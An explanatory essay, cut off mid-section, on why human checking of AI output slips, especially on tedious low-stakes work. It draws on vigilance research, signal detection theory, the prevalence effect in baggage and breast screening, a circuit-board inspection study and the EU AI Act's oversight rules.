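# Why checking of AI output slips first on tedious, low-stakes work

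## The claim and how it could be tested

The usual safeguard against mistakes in AI output is checking, which here means that a person examines the output for errors before anyone uses it. Delegation means giving a task to an AI system instead of doing it oneself, whether or not anyone checks the result.

Meeting minutes are an ordinary case. A meeting organiser has an AI system turn the recording into a page of decisions and action points, sees that the page looks like minutes, and forwards it to everyone unread. The page might give the wrong date for a delivery. This is an escaped error if it passes the check, or is never checked, and somebody then uses it. It may cause trouble in three weeks or never matter. The organiser delegated the minutes because writing them is dull, and reading them closely is nearly as dull.

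A common-sense claim about such cases is that checking weakens first, and weakens most, on tedious work where an error seems to cost little. The claim bundles together four statements, and some of them could be true while others are false:

- (a) People delegate what bores them.
- (b) What bores people to do also bores them to check.
- (c) Low stakes remove the reason to push through the boredom.
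- (d) Checking therefore falls sooner, or further, on tedious low-stakes work than on other work.

There is fairly direct evidence that people hand over boring work. In *Configuration Work* (2025), a qualitative study of people using language models (the AI systems behind chatbots), participants drifted toward using the model for boring tasks, until it had taken over everything they disliked. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), workers favoured automation by AI agents for 46.1% of 844 occupational tasks, often because it would free time for more valuable work. AI agents are systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as editing files and running programs. But one participant in *Configuration Work* described a task that had not been boring until she began using the model for it. Boredom can follow delegation as well as cause it, so measuring boredom only after people delegate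 may give the wrong order.

There is less evidence that dull work is also dull to check. Tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), who spent twelve weeks overseeing an AI system's chats with students, called the repetition "tedious" and "like a chore". They expected to mind it less if their corrections visibly changed the system's behaviour. So checking can be tedious, but someone who hates writing minutes may not also hate reading them, since reading takes a fraction of the time.

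An argument and some testimony support the idea that low stakes reduce checking. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) contrasts a cardiologist, who must scrutinise an AI system's diagnosis as if it were her own, with an employee who can accept a machine-written status email after minimal review because a mistake would do the organisation little harm. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), twelve regular users of generative AI said they adjusted their scrutiny to the stakes, but also to the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI system. These factors tend to occur together in daily life.

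Even if all of this holds, something else might weaken checking faster on other kinds of work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes how people stay competent to judge a kind of work by doing it, and how AI systems are now taking over that practice, especially in expert tasks that call for judgement. If loss of skill has the stronger effect, checking should weaken on contracts and medical scans well before it weakens on meeting minutes.

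### Separating tedium from stakes

Tedium is how unpleasant or monotonous a person finds doing or checking a task. Stakes are how much harm an error would do, to the worker or to someone else, if somebody used the output. A tedious task can have high stakes, but it is easy to confuse tedium with low stakes because so much office work is both dull and minor.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
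| **Tedious** | Minutes of a routine meeting | Checking the citations in a court filing |
| **Enjoyable** | A birthday poem for a colleague | Designing a software system |

If the claim is right, people will check the minutes least carefully of the four. If only tedium mattered, lawyers would skip checking the citations about as readily as organisers skip checking the minutes, while the poem and the design would both get a proper reading. If only stakes mattered, people would check the poem as carelessly as the minutes. A study that compares only the minutes with the software design cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the two tasks differ in both tedium and stakes.

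Where a task belongs in the table depends on the person and the occasion. Some people enjoy hunting down citations, and the minutes of a meeting that dismisses an employee are high-stakes even if the organiser finds them tedious to type up. The organiser's effort presumably depends on how serious a mistake seems, which may be a poor guide to who it ends up harming.

Minutes can also go unread for reasons other than boredom or low stakes. The error rate, meaning the share of AI outputs that contain an error before anyone checks them, may be so low that the organiser has stopped expecting to find anything. Psychologists have long studied the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, and the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Or the organiser may assume that one of the twelve people on the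 mailing list will spot any mistake, while each of them assumes the organiser will. People can also tire of evaluating AI output even when it interests them, because there is so much of it, as Hallsworth observes in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*

### What would count as evidence

A fair test of whether checking slips first on tedious, low-stakes work has to compare how the same people, or at least the same organisations, check different kinds of task. A junior lawyer and an office manager differ in training, workload and what happens to them after a mistake, so a difference in how carefully they check is weak evidence about the effect of boredom.

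It also helps to measure checking more than once, because a single low measurement doesn't show that checking has fallen. People often sent out minutes they had written themselves without rereading them. But as *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* points out, someone who composed a document already understood every choice in it, so some of the checking happened during the writing. When an AI system does the writing, that part is lost, even if the organiser's reading habits don't change.

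A test also has to measure how many errors were present, because the share a checker caught can't be calculated without that number. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 AI-written summaries and 100 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a software project, submitted for review before they are merged). If 2 of the summaries and 20 of the pull requests contain one error each, and the reviewer catches half the errors in each group, the reviewer will make 1 correction to the summaries and 10 to the pull requests. A manager who counts corrections will think the reviewer checks the summaries much less carefully, even though the reviewer is equally effective on both.

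A long run of approvals without changes, or a review with hardly any comments, does not by itself show poor checking, because the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing to correct.

Dissanayake and colleagues come close to the right design. After their interviews, they ran a laboratory study in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a planted defect that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it contained a planted defect that the tests did not reveal. Participants could find these silent defects only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or trying further examples. They knew that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their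 confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

Confidence and visible activity were both nearly useless as signs of good checking. Participants spent about 62% of the time not typing when they resolved a silent defect, against 43% when they missed it, but neither keystroke rate nor cursor movement distinguished the two outcomes. Resolved tasks also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat informative, but only when compared with other ratings by the same person. People who rated themselves more thorough than usual had generally spent longer and run the code more often. But people who usually gave high ratings were no more thorough than people who usually gave low ones, which is a good reason to use the same people throughout.

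In the same study, the share of silent defects that participants resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If the boring tasks in a future experiment happened to contain harder defects, the effect of difficulty would be mistaken for an effect of boredom. Participants also caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is fragile because it comes from six people, but it suggests that alertness after a failure may fade quickly and that measuring someone's checking only once could mislead. The experiment shows how to measure checking, but it did not vary tedium or stakes, so it leaves open where checking slips first.

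Asking people about checking is far easier, but the answers are weaker evidence. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. About half of them imagined needing extra capacity for standardised entry-level tasks such as data maintenance, and the rest imagined tasks that require judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. Managers rated the importance of human review at 4.32 out of 5 for the standardised tasks and only about 0.15 points higher for the complex ones. The survey compared tasks by complexity, which is not the same as tedium or stakes, and a manager can tick "very important" without committing to anything. Still, the ratings give a useful baseline, because if employees do check routine output much less than complex output, they are departing from what managers say they want.

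### The case for checking less

Skipping a check can be a sensible use of time. An organiser who spends twenty minutes a week reading meeting minutes that are almost always right has that much less time for work where mistakes are common or serious. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) formalises this as a threshold error rate below which a check isn't worth doing. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a guide to ways of working with AI systems, concedes that delegation "comes at the cost of disengaging with the output" but still recommends checking delegated work selectively.

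Some evidence suggests that people adjust their checking to what they know of a system. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who had struggled with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% reported verifying AI output, compared with 80.8% of the others. These self-reports probably overstate checking in both groups, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if people check more where they have met more errors.

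Automation researchers have argued over a version of this question for decades. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, so a low rate of checking can't be called complacency without first working out the right rate. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. But turning to the manual work may be a good choice. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a model of optimal monitoring to earlier data from a flight simulation. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently at first and became more efficient over time, which one would not expect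 if they were growing complacent.

So all four statements in the claim could be true and the result could still be harmless. But this defence assumes that the person knows roughly how often the system errs, and an organiser who never reads the minutes can't find out. It also assumes that the person considers all the harm a mistake could do, including to whoever is waiting for the delivery. And it applies better to people who decide to skip a check than to people who skip it without noticing. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said of accepting output unexamined, "I know I am doing it." Another admitted that on a busy day "I might not even realize".

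### Routine work in research and in law

Little research deals with minutes, status emails or similar documents. Oyemike and colleagues note that most work on trust and verification concerns high-stakes fields such as clinical decision support and legal advice, where the consequences of an error are obvious and fairly easy to measure. They find much less on the accumulated burden of routine verification. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly describes research on human oversight of AI as mostly either conceptual or confined to controlled studies of artificial verification tasks. The gap is understandable, because hardly anyone records mistakes in meeting minutes, whereas hospitals have reasons to record their errors.

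The law also deliberately concentrates on high stakes. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. In the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks", and overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Hallsworth objects that nothing in the Act ensures that overseers will have the attention or motivation for the job. According to the AI Act Documents edition of *Article 14*, the requirement will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for systems connected with products that other EU safety laws cover.

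Some routine work is exempt even within those sensitive areas. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, a system for a listed use does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and performs, for instance, only "a narrow procedural task". Freshfields, a law firm, gives as examples turning unstructured data into structured data and sorting documents into predefined classes, both of which are tedious work. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, and a provider who relies on it must document the assessment.

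Outside the high-risk category, the Act gives publishers one incentive to check. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest have had to label it, unless it has had human review or editorial control. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines human review as deliberate examination of the substance by somebody with relevant knowledge, and excludes superficial checks such as spell-checking. Neither the high-risk rules nor the labelling rule covers a company's internal minutes, so the organiser decides whether anybody reads them before they go out.

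## Clock-watching and baggage screening: why people miss rare errors

During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force suspected that its radar operators became less reliable as a shift went on. It asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and his experiments began the laboratory study of vigilance, the ability to stay alert for something that rarely happens.

### Mackworth's clock

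Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a device like a large clock, which he described in a 1948 paper. A black pointer moved round the dial in small jumps, about one a second. It made a double jump at rare and irregular moments. British military personnel watched it, typically for two hours, and pressed a button whenever they saw a double jump.

They soon began to miss double jumps. Detection fell by 10 to 15% after about half an hour and kept falling, more slowly, for the rest of the watch, according to *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*. Other laboratories found a similar pattern. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, reproduces three early curves from tasks with about thirty signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in the best of them, and from around 70% to a little above 50% in the other two.

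Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or news of how well the watcher was doing could each reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. That is discouraging for people who supervise the checking of AI output, because telling checkers to be careful is about the easiest remedy to try. Feedback did help Mackworth's watchers, but it is harder to arrange when mistakes surface late.

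### Seeing errors and flagging them

Mackworth's main result was a fall in detections, which can have more than one explanation. In the 1960s, researchers began to separate these explanations using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence.

Applied to checking, the theory assumes that each sentence in an AI-written document arouses some degree of suspicion in the reader. Wrong sentences arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the levels overlap because some errors look fine and some correct sentences look odd. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reader flags a sentence as an error. Flagging a wrong sentence is a hit, and flagging a correct one is a false alarm.

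Suppose someone reads 1,100 sentences, of which 100 are wrong. Suspicion follows a bell curve for the correct sentences and a second bell curve, 2.5 standard deviations higher, for the wrong ones. The reader flags anything more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average correct sentence. This yields 84 hits and 67 false alarms. Later in the day, with another 1,100 sentences of the same kind, the reader gets only 69 hits. At least three different changes could produce that number:

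| | Hits (of 100 wrong sentences) | False alarms (of 1,000 correct sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84 | 67 |
| Later, if d′ has dropped from 2.5 to 2.0 | 69 | 67 |
| Later, if the criterion has risen from 1.5 to 2.0 | 69 | 23 |
| Later, if the reader skips 18% of the sentences | 69 | 55 |

A manager who counted escaped errors would find 31 in each of the later cases, because only the false alarms differ. The right remedy depends on the cause. Rest might help a checker who has stopped noticing errors but do little for one who still notices oddities and has come to assume they are harmless.

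Researchers calculate sensitivity, d′, from the two rates. They convert each rate into standard deviations with the function z, and then d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). At the start that gives 1.0 − (−1.5) = 2.5. The skipping reader's rates of 69% and 5.5% give a d′ of about 2.1, so the reader appears to have become both less sensitive and more reluctant to flag, although sensitivity and willingness to flag did not change for the sentences the reader actually read. Jerison and Pickett raised the possibility of such skipping in 1963, suggesting that watchers were deciding whether to look at the display at all.

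*The vigilance decrement* recounts how the evidence on which change happens has shifted. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion became stricter during a watch, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. By the late 1970s most researchers thought that a stricter criterion was the usual result and a loss of sensitivity the exception. In 1995 a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of the conditions, by a standardised average of 0.73, and the decline appeared in a much wider range of tasks than expected.

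Thomson and colleagues disputed this kind of evidence in 2016. Many modern vigilance tasks are so easy or so short that participants rarely give false alarms. The number of false alarms then can't fall much further, so a stricter criterion lowers only the hits and looks like a loss of sensitivity. To test this, they had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included animals without four legs as lures to prompt false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the targets and lures alone, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity did not fall. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, likewise object that common vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms for reliable estimates.

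McCarley and Yamani tried to get round the problem in 2021 by varying the strength of the signal and comparing whole performance curves from early and late in the task. They found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses (moments when people failed to respond however clear the signal was). But when Román-Caballero and colleagues applied this method to data from a large comparison of laboratory and online testing, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. The stricter criterion has the firmest support of the three changes. Researchers still dispute whether people also become worse at seeing the signal or are sometimes just not looking.

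### Boredom or exhaustion

Researchers disagree about why people change in this way. Some blame understimulation, saying the task is so monotonous that the mind drifts. Others say that watching takes continuous effort, which drains a limited supply of mental resources. If monotony is the cause, checking should go wrong sooner on dull output than on interesting output. But if effort is the cause, people who spend hours checking a demanding contract could start missing errors just as soon, even if the contract interests them.

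Some of the best evidence for the drain on resources comes from an experiment that Parasuraman published in 1979. Participants listened to sounds for three blocks of fifteen minutes, at either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which they could detect without remembering earlier sounds. Others heard the same tone repeatedly and listened for one that was slightly louder, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, as they would if everyone adopted a stricter criterion. Sensitivity fell only in the group that had to rely on memory at the fast rate. It is hard to see why boredom would reduce sensitivity only in the most demanding version. However, See and colleagues later found losses of sensitivity in many other kinds of task, so the pattern is less clear than this experiment suggested.

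The best recent experiment on mind-wandering comes from visual search, where people look for a target among distracting objects. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people recruited online to look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays each. A T appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 of them and in half for the other 33. For a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked immediately afterward whether the participant had just been thinking about the search or about something else. They gave no feedback on accuracy, so that people wouldn't blame a wandering mind for a miss they had just learned about.

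People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and those in the 10% group did especially badly. In most of the statistical comparisons, the rarity of targets did little to predict misses once the researchers accounted for mind-wandering. Dewis and colleagues had expected mind-wandering to explain some of the effect of rarity and were surprised that it explained so much. They don't claim that it explains the whole effect, because one analysis still showed a direct effect of rarity and the best models fit only slightly better than the others.

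The researchers could assign people to rare or common targets, but they couldn't assign anyone to daydream, so a third factor such as low effort might have caused both the daydreaming and the misses. Mind-wandering also can't easily explain why people who faced rare targets were generally faster to say that no target was present, since people whose minds had wandered took longer to say so.

The old remedies are some evidence against the idea that the decline is simply a drain on resources, since a telephone call gives little rest. In 1958, Jenkins found that pauses of only thirty seconds every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. More recently, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* tested people on an 18-minute task. Sensitivity fell by a standardised 1.09 from the first block to the last without feedback, and by 0.40 with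 periodic feedback. Feedback doesn't reduce the work, so motivation or interest probably accounts for part of the decline. But performance still fell among people who received feedback, and Mackworth's exhortations achieved nothing. Both results count against the view that watchers simply aren't trying.

A third explanation for some of the decline is that people learn how rare the signals are, which requires neither boredom nor fatigue. In 1978, Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and argued that participants start out expecting more signals than there are, then say "yes" less often to match the true rate as they learn it. *The vigilance decrement* agrees with Broadbent's old judgement that no single theory will cover everything, and that seems right on this evidence.

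### Weapons in X-rayed bags

If people miss signals because they have learned that signals are rare, they should do so even when the task isn't a long watch for a fleeting signal. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005, in a result known as the prevalence effect. Their participants searched artificial X-ray images of baggage for forbidden objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when 1% of the bags did.

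Most researchers now favour an explanation based on two thresholds. One is how much evidence a searcher needs before calling an object a weapon, and the other is how long they will look before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and tend to give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on X-ray searches, reports that people look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Habit also plays a part in some experiments. Someone who has pressed the "nothing here" button fifty times in a row may press it again before registering what they have seen, and participants who had the chance to correct their last answer could catch such mistakes.

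*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the most recent meta-analysis, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and leaves little doubt that the effect is real. Rare targets made people's criterion stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, but did not reliably change sensitivity. The true average may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

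Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments where participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the effect in jobs where people seldom learn whether they were right, as in most checking of AI output. In some tasks without feedback, the effect even reverses. When people sort items one at a time into categories and one category becomes rare, they start to broaden its definition. A reader who goes a long time without finding a serious error in AI-written text might similarly start to flag awkward commas.

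Training does not remove the problem. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a later experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of bags. Forbidden objects were plentiful in the fourth set and scarce in the others, and the screeners were better at finding them in the fourth. Caruso and colleagues likewise found no reliable difference between professionals and novices across the studies they pooled.

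Even among rare targets, people miss the rarest most often. Players of a mobile game called Airport Scanner looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They found 27% of these rarest items, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The game did not hold other factors constant, as a controlled experiment would, but the results suggest that people track the frequency of each kind of item separately.

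High stakes don't seem to protect people much. In North American breast screening, three or four women in every thousand have cancer. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a Scientific American article by members of the research team, suggests that about half of the cancers missed in screening might be missed because they are so rare. It adds that searchers can't overcome the problem just by remembering that the search is important. Incentives can help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, participants found rare targets faster and more accurately when the researchers rewarded some targets more than others, but frequency had a stronger influence than reward when the two favored different targets.

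This complicates the claim that checking weakens first on tedious, low-stakes work. The prevalence effect alone should cause people to miss a larger share of errors wherever errors are rare, including in work where a miss could kill someone. If an AI system makes fewer mistakes in routine emails than in legal analysis, people may miss a larger share of the mistakes in the emails, even if they find both equally interesting and take both equally seriously.

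### Planted threats and bursts of practice

Airports already have a way to make threats less rare. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was false. Authorities use the results mainly for training and monitoring. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard has to take remedial training. These uses don't establish whether planted images also help screeners find real threats.

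Wolfe and colleagues had tried other remedies in 2007, such as forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the seven worked, which was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and participants received feedback. People found more of the rare targets afterwards, but they also gave more false alarms. The trained screeners also did better after a burst. Their gains in the fourth set of bags carried over to the fifth, where threats were scarce again.

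Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, compared planting extra targets in a single burst with scattering them through the work. They asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which had a T. Each student did this once without help and once with 50 extra displays with feedback. For about half the students, the extra displays came in one burst midway, and half of them had a T. For the rest, the extra displays were scattered at random, and all of them had a T. Both methods raised detection by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed very rare.

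In a second experiment, participants looked for two targets, T and O, and the researchers varied how many of the planted targets were Ts and how many were Os. The more often they planted a letter, the more its detection improved. When they planted only Ts, participants found more real Ts but no more real Os, and the reverse was true when they planted only Os.

Eye-tracking in a third experiment suggested why. Detection rose from 68% without planted targets to about 76% with them. People looked first at objects that resembled the letter they had been finding most often, but they did not look at more objects before giving up. A fourth experiment indicated that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback matters less. So planting errors makes people better at finding the kind of error they have recently been finding, but not more careful in general.

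Planted targets look less promising in medicine. According to its full title, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine the same images. That is a tough comparison, since a second reader is expensive. But Becker and colleagues note that studies disagree on whether double screening itself reduces the prevalence effect.

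Taylor and colleagues eliminated the prevalence effect by asking people to pick the object that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But people then had to pick something in every display, including those with no target. When other researchers added a second question about whether the chosen object really was a target, the effect came back.

### From luggage to AI text

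A wrong date in AI output stays on the page, whereas the double jump in Mackworth's clock test vanished as soon as it happened. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between vigilance tasks and medical screening, where the expert decides when to move on. But control over the pace doesn't prevent the prevalence effect. Participants in Dewis and colleagues' experiment could take as long as they liked over each display and still missed more of the rare targets. The risk for someone reading AI text may be in deciding too soon that they have checked a page well enough.

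The pace of the work also makes a loss of sensitivity less likely. Parasuraman found this loss with sounds arriving every two seconds, and few people read documents at anything like that rate, though somebody approving a stream of machine-made labels might come close. A stricter criterion appears at slow rates too, so it is the more plausible worry for somebody working through a queue of AI-written summaries. The vigilance decrement hardly applies to the organiser who reads one page of minutes a week, because that isn't keeping a watch. The prevalence effect could still build up as the organiser comes to expect no errors after months of clean minutes, but the search experiments packed hundreds of trials into a single session and can't show whether that happens over months.

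How rare an error in text is also depends on whether you count summaries or sentences. If one AI-written summary in ten contains a single wrong sentence, and each summary has forty sentences, then 10% of the summaries contain an error but only 0.25% of the sentences do. A summary is more like a bag and a sentence is more like an object inside it, so 10% is probably the better figure to compare with the baggage experiments. It falls within the range that Caruso and colleagues counted as low, although most of the studies they pooled used rates of 2 to 5%.

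The variety of errors is a bigger difference. A participant looking for a T knows what a T looks like. AI-written minutes might contain a wrong date, a decision that nobody made, or an action point assigned to the wrong person. They might also leave out an objection, which a reader can notice only by remembering the meeting, much as Parasuraman's listeners had to remember the usual loudness. Becker and colleagues' second experiment suggests that planting wrong dates in minutes would help people find wrong dates but not missing objections. Planted errors would have to cover many kinds of mistake, and each kind would then appear less often and help less.

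Readers may put less effort into checking AI text after a machine has already checked it, whereas nobody had inspected the bags in Wolfe's experiments before the participants did. Fluent writing can have a similar effect. Hallsworth argues that language models' caveats and apparent self-analysis give the impression of an internal supervisor who would have noticed a mistake, and that this invites people to relax.

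Studies of people working with AI over long periods tend to measure how they feel. Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers in which a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. He contrasts this overload with the inattention of people who approve one acceptable output after another, and he thinks the same person could experience both on the same day. The survey did not measure how many errors the tired workers missed. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues measured missed errors, but each participant completed only six tasks, far too few to show a decline over a long run.

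Finally, many checks of AI output take minutes, and the hard part is confirming a suspected error. A reader can glance at a citation and feel mildly suspicious, but finding out whether it is right means opening the source and reading it. The clock and baggage experiments had no comparable step. This extra work gives people a reason to let mild suspicions go, which signal detection theory calls a stricter criterion, and doing so may sometimes be sensible. Longer checks also mean that planted errors take up more time. Becker and colleagues added one planted target for every five real displays, which adds little work when a display takes a few seconds. For somebody with 250 documents to check at five minutes each, the same ratio would add more than four hours, and someone would have to make sure every planted error was removed before the documents were used.

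## Circuit-board inspection: checking after a machine has checked

Some factories have a person inspect a product after a machine does, in the hope that each will catch what the other misses. The same hope applies when an office has an AI system proofread a report before an employee reads it. But the second check adds little if the person relaxes because of the first. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people relax in this way when they inspect circuit boards after a robot, in *Lean back or lean in?*.

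### Looking at the board and noticing the defect

Forty-two students each searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The software blurred the images, and the students moved a small square with the mouse to bring one part at a time into focus. The researchers could therefore record how much of each board a student had uncovered and how long the search took.

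About half of the students worked alone. The rest worked after Panda, an industrial robot arm that appeared to photograph each board and put red marks around the defects. The researchers asked this second group to find anything Panda had missed and to remove any wrong marks. Panda's inspection was staged, but no participant expressed doubt about it. The students who worked alone also saw the robot, but the researchers told them it was inspecting other boards.

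The task had four blocks of 80 images, each with 24 defects. Panda marked every defect in the first three blocks and missed five in the fourth. The task took about 90 minutes, and nobody received feedback on their accuracy.

| | Working alone | Working after the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked defects in blocks 1 to 3 | 72 | 0 |
| Unmarked defects in block 4 | 24 | 5 |
| Average number found of the five that the robot missed | 4.2 | 3.3 |

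People who worked alone found 85% of the five critical defects on average, and people who worked after the robot found 66%. This difference could only appear in the last block, because the robot had missed no defects until then, so attention might have slipped in the first ten minutes or only after an hour.

The two groups seemed to search equally hard. Both uncovered about 90% of each image and sped up at the same rate, from about 19 seconds an image in the first block to 11 in the last two. The statistical comparison of effort left out the fourth block, where the misses occurred, but the averages for that block were similar too. In a questionnaire afterwards, both groups said they had tried hard, done well and felt responsible for the task.

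Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people in the robot's team kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. They point to two earlier studies with similar results. In a 2012 experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, people working with an automated assistant called up the information they needed to detect an error, but missed the error and had no idea what the information had been. In 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens reported that most of the pilots they studied looked at the flight mode display without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation.

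If this is right, a manager can't confirm that someone checked a document by recording how far they scrolled or how long they had it open. Time was a somewhat better guide in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, where programmers spent longer on the defects they resolved than on those they missed. But finding a silent defect in code takes some reasoning, whereas a scratch on a circuit board is either noticed or not.

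The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. It comes from five defects and a sample large enough to detect only large differences between the groups. The reported p-value, 0.029, also seems to come from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07 for the same test statistic, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers registered their prediction in advance, so a one-sided test is defensible, but the evidence is weaker than the published p-value makes it look.

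### Social loafing

Cymek and colleagues had expected to find social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. A 1993 meta-analysis of research on human teams by Karau and Williams linked it mainly to a loss of motivation when nobody can identify or evaluate each person's contribution. People also loaf more when a colleague performs well, when their own work duplicates the colleague's, and when the task seems to have little value.

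Most of these conditions applied to the people who worked after the robot. The robot was nearly perfect, their work largely repeated its work, and they knew that the aim was the best possible result for the team. Karau and Williams's last condition connects loafing with low stakes, since a task may seem to have little value if errors on it seem harmless. Someone who receives meeting minutes might skim them both because a colleague has supposedly read them and because errors in them seem harmless.

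There is more direct evidence of loafing when both checkers are human. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second put in less effort, checking less and less often, and missed more defects than people who did the whole job alone.

The evidence for loafing alongside machines is weaker. In 2020, Onnasch and Panayotidis asked people to fill gift bags with cotton balls, alone or with a human or robot partner. Participants filled about as many bags and made about as many mistakes in every condition, though they tended to report less effort with the robot. A later series of experiments, *Idle Minds*, found that the effect of AI teammates on loafing varied. Cymek told Robohub, in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, that the main limitation of the circuit-board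 study was its laboratory setting, and that the next step was to test skilled workers who routinely work with robots. People may loaf less when they know researchers are watching than they would at work, so the experiment could have underestimated the problem.

Part of the difference between the groups could also be a prevalence effect rather than loafing. The people who worked alone were finding about 19 defects in every block, while those who worked after Panda searched 240 images with no unmarked defects, then met five in the next 80. The baggage experiments found a prevalence effect in people who had no partner to rely on.

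A third group, working alone on boards with no defects in the first three blocks and five in the last, could have separated the two explanations. If its members had found only 3.3 of the five, rarity would have been enough to explain the result, and if they had found 4.2, the robot's involvement would have mattered in itself. People who search for rare targets tend to give up sooner, and the robot's partners did not, which counts slightly against rarity. But the partners might still have demanded more evidence before they called a speck a scratch.

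The same ambiguity arises when someone reads text that an AI system has already corrected. The first check makes the remaining errors rarer and also gives the reader something else to rely on. To find out which of these is weakening the second check, an organisation would have to change one without the other, for example by not telling some readers about the first check.

### Boredom or too much to do

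In the American Banker article *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business gives a common explanation of why people miss errors in the output of automated systems: "People just aren't great at boring vigilance tasks." He also mentions the rarity of errors and the feeling that the job doesn't matter, and he thinks people will struggle to concentrate even if an error would be very expensive for the bank.

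The best-known laboratory experiment on automation complacency does not fit this explanation well. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand to stay on a target and managed the fuel, while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants were supposed to catch those themselves.

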